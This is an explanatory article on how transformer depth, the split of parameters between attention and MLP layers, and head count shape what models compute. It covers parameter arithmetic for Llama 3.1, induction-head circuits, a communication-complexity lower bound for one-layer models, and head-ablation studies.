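# How depth, parameter allocation and the placement of attention and MLP layers shape what a transformer can compute

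## What a transformer layer does and where its parameters are

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in a language model, returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Most large language models since then have kept its basic design, a stack of layers that have the same structure but different parameters, which are the numbers set by training. The number of layers is the model's depth. Each layer (or block) has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) transforms the information at each position separately.

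Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in depth, in how their parameters are split between attention and MLPs, and in the order of their sublayers. Following one token through one layer helps show why these differences might affect what a model can compute.

### One token's way through a layer

To process the token "it" in the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the model first looks the token up in an embedding table, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. The length d of that vector is the model's width, which is 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and 8192 in Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model Meta released in July 2024.

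This vector is the start of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. A sublayer reads the stream at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. No sublayer overwrites the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later one adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, perhaps because space in the stream is scarce.

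Attention comes first. The sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. For "it", the head takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at every position up to and including "it" itself. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, since the model must not use text that it has yet to predict. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head averages the values with these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

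softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. The division keeps the scores at a moderate size. The dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance components has variance dₖ, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely moves the weights. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, finally carries the averaged value back to width d, ready for addition to the stream.

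If a head at "it" puts most of its weight on "cat", it copies some of the information in the stream at "cat" into the stream at "it". Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies and how the copy enters the stream. They also show that the usual method of concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix is mathematically the same as running each head on its own and adding up the outputs. This is why it makes sense to speak of what an individual head does.

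The MLP then takes the updated vector at "it". It multiplies the vector by an up-projection matrix W₁, which expands it to a larger inner width, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a down-projection matrix W₂ to return to width d:

MLP(x) = f(xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the original design f is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and the expansion would gain nothing. The units of the inner layer are the MLP's neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as a memory with a key that responds to an input pattern and a value that the neuron contributes to the output.

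Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP at "it" receives only the vector at "it", so it can use "cat" only if an attention head has already moved that information there. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with no layers can at best predict the next token from the present one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A sublayer can also use only what earlier sublayers have written. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's result, although the MLP that follows can use all of them. The same limit applies across positions. If a result first appears in the stream at "cat" in layer 40, "it" can receive that result in layer 41 at the earliest, because attention reads every position as it stands when the layer begins. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) states that without recurrence across layers, a model's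 depth limits the number of computation steps it can perform. An 80-layer model can therefore run at most 160 sublayers in sequence before it produces a token.

### Where the normalisation goes

One detail remains. Sums of many outputs can grow large, and transformers therefore normalise vectors along the way. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift; most current models use a simplified variant. The standard arrangement today is Pre-LN, in which each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. Csordás and colleagues write the complete layer in four lines, with h for the stream, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output:

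```
a  = Attention(Norm(h))
h' = h + a
m  = MLP(Norm(h'))
h_next = h' + m
```

The 2017 design instead normalised the stream itself after each addition, an arrangement now called Post-LN. Engineers moved away from it because Post-LN models were hard to train. They had to start with a tiny learning rate and raise it slowly, a procedure called warm-up. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a Post-LN model on German-to-English translation and got a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 8.45 without warm-up, against about 34 with it. They proved, for a simplified model at the start of training, that Post-LN produces large gradients near the output while Pre-LN keeps them well-behaved. Their Pre-LN models reached comparable results without warm-up.

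*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pre-LN is still dominant, but that recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs that alter the residual pathway. These designs either run several streams in parallel or give a layer direct access to the outputs of much earlier layers. A single additive stream accurately describes most models in the literature on transformer internals, but only approximately describes some of the newest.

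### Counting the parameters

Suppose an attention sublayer has h heads, each with queries, keys and values of length d/h. Each head's query matrix has d × d/h entries, so the query matrices of all the heads together have d². The key matrices, the value matrices and the output matrix also total d² each, so the sublayer has 4d² parameters regardless of the number of heads.

The MLP's inner width is conventionally 4d; Vaswani and colleagues used 2048 for a model width of 512. The up-projection has d × 4d entries and the down-projection 4d × d, so the MLP has 8d² parameters. With the 4d² in attention, a layer has about 12d². Two thirds of these are in the MLP, which is the proportion Geva and colleagues give for a typical transformer. Biases and normalisation parameters are too few to matter.

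A model with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters in those layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made this formula standard. For 48 layers of width 1600, the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2, the formula gives 1.47 billion. It excludes the embedding table and the matrix at the top of the stack that turns the final vector into scores for the vocabulary. These are a negligible share of the parameters in large models, but not in small ones. In the widest of the 400-million-parameter models in *DepthBench*, only 284 million of the 407 million parameters are in the layers.

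### How Llama 3.1 70B departs from the classic count

Two changes since 2017 have shifted the balance towards the MLP.

One of them concerns keys and values. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and has to load them from memory for each new token, which can take longer than the calculation itself. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. They converted T5 XXL, a model with about 11 billion parameters, by averaging the keys and values within each group and then continuing training for 5% of the original number of steps. With eight groups, the average score over seven tasks was 47.1, against 47.2 for the unconverted model, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. They did not compare the converted model with a grouped model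 trained from scratch, and they tested only models with a separate encoder. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that grouped-query attention has become the predominant choice in large language models.

Sharing also removes parameters. *GQKVA* (2023) gives the combined parameter count of the query, key and value matrices as d × (d + 2 × g × head length), where g is the number of shared groups. When g equals the number of heads, the count is the standard 3d².

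The other change is the gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the input component by component before the down-projection. In SwiGLU, the common version, one projection passes through a smooth nonlinear function before the multiplication. Shazeer (2020) tested several such gates in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated MLP has three matrices instead of the usual two, so he cut the inner width by a third to keep the parameter count and computation equal. SwiGLU still lowered the error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. It lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

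Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, a width d of 8192, an inner width of 28,672, 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the head length as 128. The parameter counts below are calculated from these figures. The query and output matrices have d² entries each, about 67.1 million. The key and value matrices have only d²/8 each because they serve 8 heads instead of 64. Attention therefore has 2.25d² parameters per layer, or 151 million. The MLP has three matrices and an inner width of 3.5d, so it has 10.5d² parameters, or 705 million. The MLP's share of the layer is 10.5 / 12.75, about 82%.

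The same calculation for all three sizes of the family gives:

| Model | Layers | Width d | Inner width | Query / key-value heads | Attention per layer | MLP per layer | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic count | any | d | 4d | equal numbers | 4d² | 8d² | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4096 | 14,336 | 32 / 8 | 2.5d² | 10.5d² | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8192 | 28,672 | 64 / 8 | 2.25d² | 10.5d² | 82% |
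| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 128 / 8 | 2.125d² | 9.75d² | 82% |

The 70B model's 80 layers have 856 million parameters each, or 68.5 billion together. Its two vocabulary matrices, each 128,000 × 8192, add 2.1 billion. The total is about 70.5 billion, consistent with the nominal 70 billion.

The shift comes from shared keys and values and a wider MLP, not from gating itself. A gated MLP with the inner width that Shazeer used would still have 8d² parameters. In the 70B model, sharing keys and values would alone raise the MLP's share from 67% to 78%. The rest of the increase comes from Meta's choice of an inner width of 3.5d, compared with about 2.7d under Shazeer's rule.

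Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The number of parameters can then grow much faster than the computation per token. DeepSeek V3 does this in most of its 61 layers, according to *LIMINAL* (2025), whereas Meta kept a single MLP per layer in Llama 3 to keep training stable.

### Parameters are not computation

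A share of 82% of the parameters does not mean 82% of the computation, because attention also performs operations that use no parameters. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. The parameter-free operations in attention compare each query with all the earlier keys and average the values. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that these add 2Lnd operations per token for a text of n tokens, so their number over the whole text grows with the square of its length.

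This hardly mattered for the short texts used in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues worked with 1024 tokens and left the term out of their estimates of training compute because it is small when the width is well above n/12. Applying their formula to Llama 3.1 70B gives extra compute equal to about 8% of the compute for the model's parameters at 8000 tokens, and about 120% at 128,000 tokens, the model's maximum. Grouped keys and values do not reduce this extra compute, since all 64 query heads still compute their own attention weights over the text. In narrow models, the extra compute exceeds the compute for the parameters at shorter text lengths, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which concerns small but capable models, keeps the term in.

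### Four choices for the designer

Someone who has settled on a total number of parameters still has four things to decide.

At a fixed parameter budget, a deeper model must be narrower. The parameter count grows with Ld², so doubling the number of layers means dividing the width by about 1.4. The models in *DepthBench* with roughly 400 million parameters range from 16 layers of width 1216 to 70 layers of width 640. More layers allow longer chains of dependent steps, but a narrower stream leaves less room for the results of each step.

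The number of heads does not affect the classic parameter count, as the derivation showed. More heads can copy from more places at once, but each works with shorter queries, keys and values. When Meta scaled up from 70 to 405 billion parameters, it kept the head length at 128 by doubling both the width and the number of query heads.

The MLP has twice as many parameters as attention in the classic design and nearly five times as many in Llama 3.1 70B. Only experiments can show which ratio gives the best model. The order of the sublayers is also a design choice, and changing it leaves the parameter count the same. Every sublayer takes in a vector of width d and returns one of the same width, so the arithmetic does not require attention and MLP sublayers to alternate.

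Kaplan and colleagues trained models of equal size and different shape, and found that the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 layers of width 4288 came within 3% of one with 48 layers of width 1600. This is serious evidence that shape matters little for overall performance, but the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which may not need a long chain of steps. A model could entirely lack a specific ability with little effect on that average. The effect of shape is therefore easier to see in tasks whose required steps are known exactly.

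## Copying a repeated pattern: why one attention layer fails and two succeed

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* repeats the name Dursley many times. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". A simple rule for predicting the next token is to find the most recent earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Once the full name has appeared, this rule completes it whenever "D" comes up again. The rule also works for names that never occurred in training, so a memorised table of token pairs cannot replace it.

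Elhage and colleagues called an attention head that carries out this rule an induction head. They found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers but not in transformers with one. The task is simple enough that we can explain exactly why.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

To see what one layer can do, Elhage and colleagues trained models without MLPs and multiplied each head's matrices together until both ends of the product were tokens. With W_E for the embedding table, W_U for the matrix that produces the final vocabulary scores (called logits), and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for a head's query, key, value and output matrices, the two products are

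query-key circuit: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value circuit: W_U W_O W_V W_E

The query-key and output-value circuits are matrices with one row and one column for every vocabulary entry. An entry in the query-key circuit is the attention score between a current token and an earlier one. An entry in the output-value circuit is how much an attended token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. Once the attention weights are known, the logits are the sum of the current token's contribution through W_U W_E and the effects of earlier tokens through each head, weighted by attention.

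A head in a one-layer model therefore links an earlier token, the current token and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram, and "keep … in mind" is an example. The head stores the link from "keep" to "in" separately from the link from "keep" to "mind", which causes errors. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The algorithm of a one-layer model is fully understood, but its contents are hard to read in full because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one circuit has 2.5 billion entries.

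By the measure that Elhage and colleagues used, 10 of the 12 heads in one single-layer model copied tokens, raising the logits of those they attended to. But this kind of copying cannot complete a repeated name such as "Dursley". At the second "D", a head would have to attend to "urs" because "D" came before it, but the key at "urs" depends only on that token and its position. Attending to the first "D" does not help either, since the value there contains only "D". The head can copy "urs" only if training has already made it a likely successor of "D". Some heads came close in special cases. At the fragment "R", they attended to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph", which works because the link between fragment and whole word is the same in every text.

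### The same name with two layers

With a second layer, the first can write a record into the residual stream for the second to read. Here is the stream after the first layer for a text in which "Mr Dursley" comes early and "Mrs D" comes later:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 30 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | … | Mrs | D |
| Record of the preceding token | none | Mr | D | urs | … | … | Mrs |

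A previous-token head in the first layer writes the bottom row. At each position, it attends to the previous position and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. Position 3 then holds both its own token, "urs", and the previous token, "D".

In the second layer, the induction head at position 31 forms its query from the token "D". Its keys come from the records, not the tokens, so the highest score falls on position 3, where the record matches "D". The value at position 3 comes from the token, "urs", and the output-value circuit raises the logit of "urs". After "urs" is added to the text, the same steps produce "ley".

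In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2025), Wang and Sato write out weights that do this, building on earlier work by Bietti and colleagues. They assume that token embeddings are close to orthogonal, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space are. The key matrix of the second layer is then a sum over tokens k:

W_K = Σₖ w(k) (W_O W_V w(k))ᵀ

Here w(k) is the embedding of token k, and W_O and W_V belong to the previous-token head. The first layer copies "D" into the stream at "urs" as W_O W_V w(D). Multiplying this by W_K gives back w(D), which matches the query at the second "D" and almost nothing else.

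The previous-token head needs information about position, and how well it works depends on the type of position encoding. In Wang and Sato's analysis of one step of gradient descent, a model that adds a separate vector for each absolute position learns a preference for the preceding token that weakens in proportion to 1/t at position t, so the circuit misses patterns late in the text. Encoding relative distance avoids this. Wang and Sato also prove that with a third layer, a transformer can implement induction without any position encoding.

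Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where the model could not rely on the usual statistics of language. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that the rule specifies.

### Composition through keys, queries and values

Two attention heads compose when the later head reads the earlier head's output, which can enter the later head's keys, queries or values.

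The Dursley circuit uses key composition, in which the previous-token head changes the keys that the induction head matches against. Query composition can produce the same behaviour, and it also takes two attention layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "D" to the first and copies the first "D"'s position. The later head shifts that position forward by one to form its query, and so attends to "urs".

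Value composition changes what a head moves without changing its attention pattern. If one head copies from B to C and a later head copies from C to D, the pair acts as a single head that copies from B to D. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Removing the contribution of all such pairs had little effect on their two-layer model, whereas key composition made induction possible.

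The original diagram of that model showed only one first-layer head feeding the induction heads, because a software bug had distorted the measurement. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which presumably lets them match longer stretches of text.

Composition makes the model harder to interpret. An induction head's attention pattern shows which token it copies, but not why it attends there. The previous-token head looks uninformative on its own, and its purpose is visible only in the product of its output matrix with the key matrix of a head in the next layer.

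### The abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters during training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period and the loss curve showed a visible bump, but none of these changes appeared in one-layer models.

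Coincidence in time could have another cause. As Olsson and colleagues noted themselves, the models may have learned at that point to compose layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's job without a layer of its own. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. The experiment identifies what one-layer models were missing: a key that carries the preceding token.

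Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models, more than 50,000 removals in all. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They had no such ablations for their large models, and graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
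| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later work has supported the claim about copying but weakened the claim about in-context learning in general. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on repeating synthetic sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a second kind of induction head that copies whole words by meaning. Removing the heads that copy single tokens made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. The ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) suggest that models rely on a different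 set of heads, called function-vector heads, to learn a task from a few examples.

In the most direct test, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each. One model's loss excluded every token that could be predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching token pair, which removed 31.7% of all tokens. This model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the abrupt change did not occur. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as giving a country's capital after a few examples, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

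Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss difference at positions that copying cannot predict, and the sudden jump disappeared even in the ordinary model, so the 2022 measure had mostly tracked copying. Their results are strong evidence that other in-context learning does not require the abrupt change. They do not show that such learning is wholly independent of induction heads, because the modified model still had some weak ones and the main comparison rests on one training run of each model.

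The time at which induction heads form also depends on the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives, for a simplified model, a training time that grows with the square of the input length. A dedicated copying component can also take over some of the copying from attention. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with such a component copied better and formed fewer induction heads.

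### How large a single layer would have to be

That one-layer models do not learn induction leaves open whether they could do it with the right weights. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that they cannot unless they are large. Their measure of size is the number of heads h times the width m times the number of bits p that the model uses for each number. If a one-layer transformer solves the task on every text of length n, even with a vocabulary of three symbols, then

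hmp = Ω(n)

which means that the size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof uses the INDEX problem from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob has a number i and wants to know her i-th bit. Alice can send Bob only one message, and she doesn't know i. The message must have at least k bits, because otherwise two different strings would produce the same message. Bob would then give the same answer for both strings at a position where they differ, and one of those answers would be wrong.

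Sanford and colleagues turn this into an induction task by having Alice and Bob write alternate tokens. Bob writes a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 0110 and Bob wants the third bit, the text is

0 **0** 0 **1** ? **1** 0 **0** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. Induction at the last position finds the earlier question mark and returns the token after it, which is the bit Bob wants.

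Suppose now that a single layer can do this. At the last position, each head computes a weighted average of the values. The score and value at each earlier position depend only on that position's own token and place, and on the final question mark, which both parties know. The average therefore separates into

(A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

where A is the sum of the values at Alice's positions, each multiplied by the exponential of its score, and Z_A is the sum of those exponentials. B and Z_B are the same for the remaining positions, and Bob can compute them himself. Alice only has to send A/Z_A, which is a vector of m numbers, and log Z_A, which is one number. For all heads together this takes at most Chmp bits, where C is a constant. Bob can then finish the model's calculation and read off the answer. Since INDEX requires k bits and n = 2k + 1, it follows that hmp is at least (n − 1)/2C.

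Alice's contribution to the average cannot depend on where Bob put his question mark, so it has to preserve every bit he might want. An MLP after the attention layer cannot help, because the proof already allows any function to be applied to the layer's output. The argument does not apply to the smeared key, because the key at Alice's bit then depends on Bob's token before it. Two ordinary layers achieve the same effect in sequence. The first copies each of Bob's tokens to the neighbouring bit, and the second puts its weight on the bit next to the question mark. If the vocabulary has no more than n symbols, a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about log n bits of precision are enough.

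Sanford and colleagues call the one-layer size "exponentially larger" because they compare n with log n. The requirement is only linear in n, so a very wide layer can meet it. A single layer with the 64 heads and width 8192 of Llama 3.1 70B, at 16 bits per number, has an hmp of about 8.4 million, far more than the roughly 64,000 bits Alice's message needs for a text of 128,000 tokens. The theorem therefore does not exclude a single layer of that size for the three-symbol task, and the practical evidence against one comes from the training results.

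Researchers have since used similar arguments for other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a single layer cannot recognize correctly nested brackets unless its size grows with the length of the text. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) adapts the INDEX proof to show that the size of a single layer performing depth-first search on a dense graph must grow with the square of the number of nodes. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) describes a newer method that gives lower bounds for one-layer models even with infinite precision.

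### Longer patterns and the work of the MLP

Matching only the last token is often not enough. "Mrs" may precede several names, and a model would do better to match the last few tokens and weigh each continuation by how often it occurred. The formal version of this task uses a Markov chain of order k, a random sequence in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the last k tokens. The model is not given these probabilities, so it has to find every earlier place where the same k tokens occurred and count what came next.

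Earlier constructions used either two layers with a number of heads that grows with k, or three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for every k.

The construction compares two summaries. One, v, describes the k tokens before a position. The other, u, describes the last k tokens including the current one. If v at some earlier position equals u at the end of the text, the token at that position once followed the present pattern and belongs in the count. Both summaries weight tokens by powers of three, with the largest weight on the oldest, so the order of the tokens is not lost. For k = 2 and a text ending in "a b c", the summaries at "c" are

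v = ¾a + ¼b

u = ¾b + ¼c

where the letters stand for the tokens' vectors. With two heads in the first layer, one could compute v and the other u, and the second layer could compare them. That design saves a layer at the price of a head.

With only one head in the first layer, attention supplies v, and the MLP has to work out u. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight in v. A ReLU with a suitable bias can therefore set everything else to zero and, with normalisation, isolate "a". The MLP then removes "a" from v and adds the current token, which is still available in the residual stream:

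u = (12v − 9a + c) / 4

The second attention layer scores each position by the cosine similarity between its v and the final u. This similarity reaches 1 only for an exact match. When the model multiplies these scores by a large constant, the softmax spreads nearly all the weight evenly over the matching positions. Averaging the tokens at those positions gives the frequencies.

The construction has only two attention layers, but it needs more computation elsewhere. The MLP between them has several layers with skip connections, more than the two matrices of a standard MLP. The width also grows with the vocabulary. Longer patterns need no more attention layers, but the precision needed for each parameter grows with k because the construction packs k tokens into one vector.

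The proof also does not show that training finds these weights. A two-layer model trained on chains of order three did develop a first-layer pattern close to the predicted one, with attention increasing over the three preceding positions and dropping to zero beyond them. The theorem about learning covers only chains of order one, in a reduced model where gradient descent adjusts the position weights and a single attention scale. It assumes that the MLP already gives the right output. This is a mild assumption for order one, because u is then the current token, which the skip connection supplies. For longer patterns, the MLP has to learn the reconstruction, and no one has yet proved that gradient descent will find it.

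## How many heads a layer has and how a circuit spreads over them

The simplest circuit that completes a repeated name needs one previous-token head and one induction head. Trained models have many more heads, with 144 in the smallest GPT-2 and 1024 in Llama 2 7B. In the classic design, changing the number of heads in a layer doesn't change the parameter count, but it affects what each head can do. It may also affect how many heads share a task, which matters for finding the circuit behind an ability.

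### The cost of narrower heads

In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", one head can attend from "it" to "cat" while another attends from "it" to "slept". A single head would have to split its attention weight between the two words and copy a blend of them. But each of the h heads in a layer of width d works in only d/h dimensions.

More heads make each head worse at matching. For a current position with stream vector x and an earlier one with stream vector y, a head's score before scaling is

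xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ y

where the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K each have d rows and d/h columns. Their product, the matching matrix, has d × d entries, but its rank (the number of independent directions it can use) is at most d/h. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the example of GPT-2, where the matrix is 768 × 768 and its rank at most 64. For a width of 1024, the trade-off is:

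| Heads | Head length | Maximum rank per head | Query and key parameters per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 524,288 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 131,072 |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 32,768 |

The query and key parameters add up to about 2.1 million in each case. With 64 heads, each head compares positions using only 16 numbers per position. If two earlier positions differ only in directions that the head's key matrix maps to zero, they get the same score. Copying is limited in the same way, since the value also has only 16 components.

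This limit is called the low-rank bottleneck, after the 2020 paper *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* by Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Ignoring the mask, a head's scores for a text of n tokens form an n × n matrix whose rank is at most the head length, d/h. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, so the logarithms of the attention weights differ from the scores only by one constant per row, which can raise the rank by at most one. A head therefore cannot produce a pattern of weights whose logarithms form a matrix of rank above d/h + 1. If d/h is at least n and the stream vectors are linearly independent, a head can produce any pattern of positive weights with a suitable choice of W_Q and W_K.

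By this standard, the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, with a length of 128, are a thousand times too short for a text of 128,000 tokens. They still work, probably because a head seldom needs an arbitrary pattern. Putting nearly all the weight on one position takes only two dimensions. If the keys are evenly spaced points on a circle, a query pointing towards one key has its largest dot product with that key, and if the scores are large enough, the softmax gives that key nearly all the weight. The required scores grow with the square of the number of positions, so very narrow heads need high precision. Wang also notes that the effective rank of trained matrices is often far below the limit. The bottleneck limits what a narrow head can represent, but it is weak evidence that the heads of current models are too narrow.

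### Early pruning work

In 2019, two research groups studied whether models need all their heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig published *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, and Voita and colleagues stated their answer in their title, "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned". Pruning means permanently removing heads from a trained model.

If removing a head doesn't hurt a model's performance, the head may have done nothing useful, or another head may do the same work. Removing one head at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Later studies of circuits have the same difficulty.

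### Induction in three models of similar size

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared induction in three open models that use about a billion parameters per token: OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion total parameters. The test used 2000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair A B and ended with a second A, so the correct prediction was B.

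To find the induction heads, Xu measured each head's selectivity, defined as

selectivity = attention to the target positions ÷ 1/(T − k)

where T is the number of tokens in the context and k the number of target positions. For induction, the target is the token after the first A. The reported numbers do not fit this formula. With 256 tokens and one target it cannot exceed 255, yet Xu reports an induction score of 681 in a smaller model and previous-token scores of up to about 10⁸. The actual baseline was presumably the average attention that the head gave to other positions. Selectivity can still rank the heads of one model, but a threshold of 50 does not correspond to a fixed share of attention.

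Xu then set the outputs of all heads above a chosen threshold to zero:

| Model | Heads in the model | Accuracy when intact | Heads removed | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 1.00% | 2 | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4.80% | 4 | 0.00% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 6 | 0.05% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 11 | 0.00% |

Xu concludes that OLMo relies on two highly specialized heads for induction and OLMoE on four heads, while Pythia spreads induction over six or more. Several of these Pythia heads also attend strongly to the first token.

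The percentages are small. OLMo's 1.00% is 20 correct answers out of 2000, and removing two heads reduced that to one correct answer. Twenty correct answers is far above chance, since B comes from a pool of nearly 10,000 tokens, but it is weak evidence for a claim about how a model copies.

The random controls also gave uneven results. When Xu removed equally many other heads from the same layers, accuracy rose to 4.40% in Pythia (for the three-head set) and to 2.20% in OLMo (for a three-head set that includes the two specialists). In OLMoE it fell to 1.30%, a loss of nearly three quarters, which Xu attributes to the many other induction-related heads in these layers. Each figure comes from a single random draw.

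Xu repeated the control with eight more draws, matched to the larger set of heads with a selectivity of at least 10. OLMo's accuracy stayed between 0.75% and 1.95%, while Pythia's averaged 8.02% but ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The original Pythia draw for this set had given 36.05%, nine times the accuracy of the intact model. Xu could not find a consistent cause. The Pythia result is hard to interpret because removing arbitrary heads can change accuracy more than removing the induction heads does. Ordinary web text provides better evidence for the four OLMoE heads, since removing them there reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

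The count of two heads in OLMo also includes only the heads that perform the last step of the circuit. Removing the nine heads that attend most selectively to the preceding token reduced OLMo's accuracy to zero as well. Removing eight such heads reduced Pythia's accuracy to zero and OLMoE's to 0.30%.

### What the comparison cannot show

Comparing the three models does not isolate the effect of head count. Pythia has the fewest heads and spreads induction the most, but OLMo and OLMoE have the same number of heads and spread it to different degrees. Pythia was also trained on different text from the other two and runs its attention and MLP sublayers in parallel, while OLMoE has experts in place of single MLPs. Xu also had only one trained copy of each model.

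The Pythia models share their training data and general design. According to the model list in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Pythia 410M has 384 heads of dimension 64, and Pythia 1B has 128 heads of dimension 256. Xu found 11 heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50 in the smaller model and 3 in the larger one. The difference is consistent with a circuit spreading over more heads when each head is narrower, but these heads make up a similar share of all heads in both models (2.9% and 2.3%), and the models also differ in depth and width.

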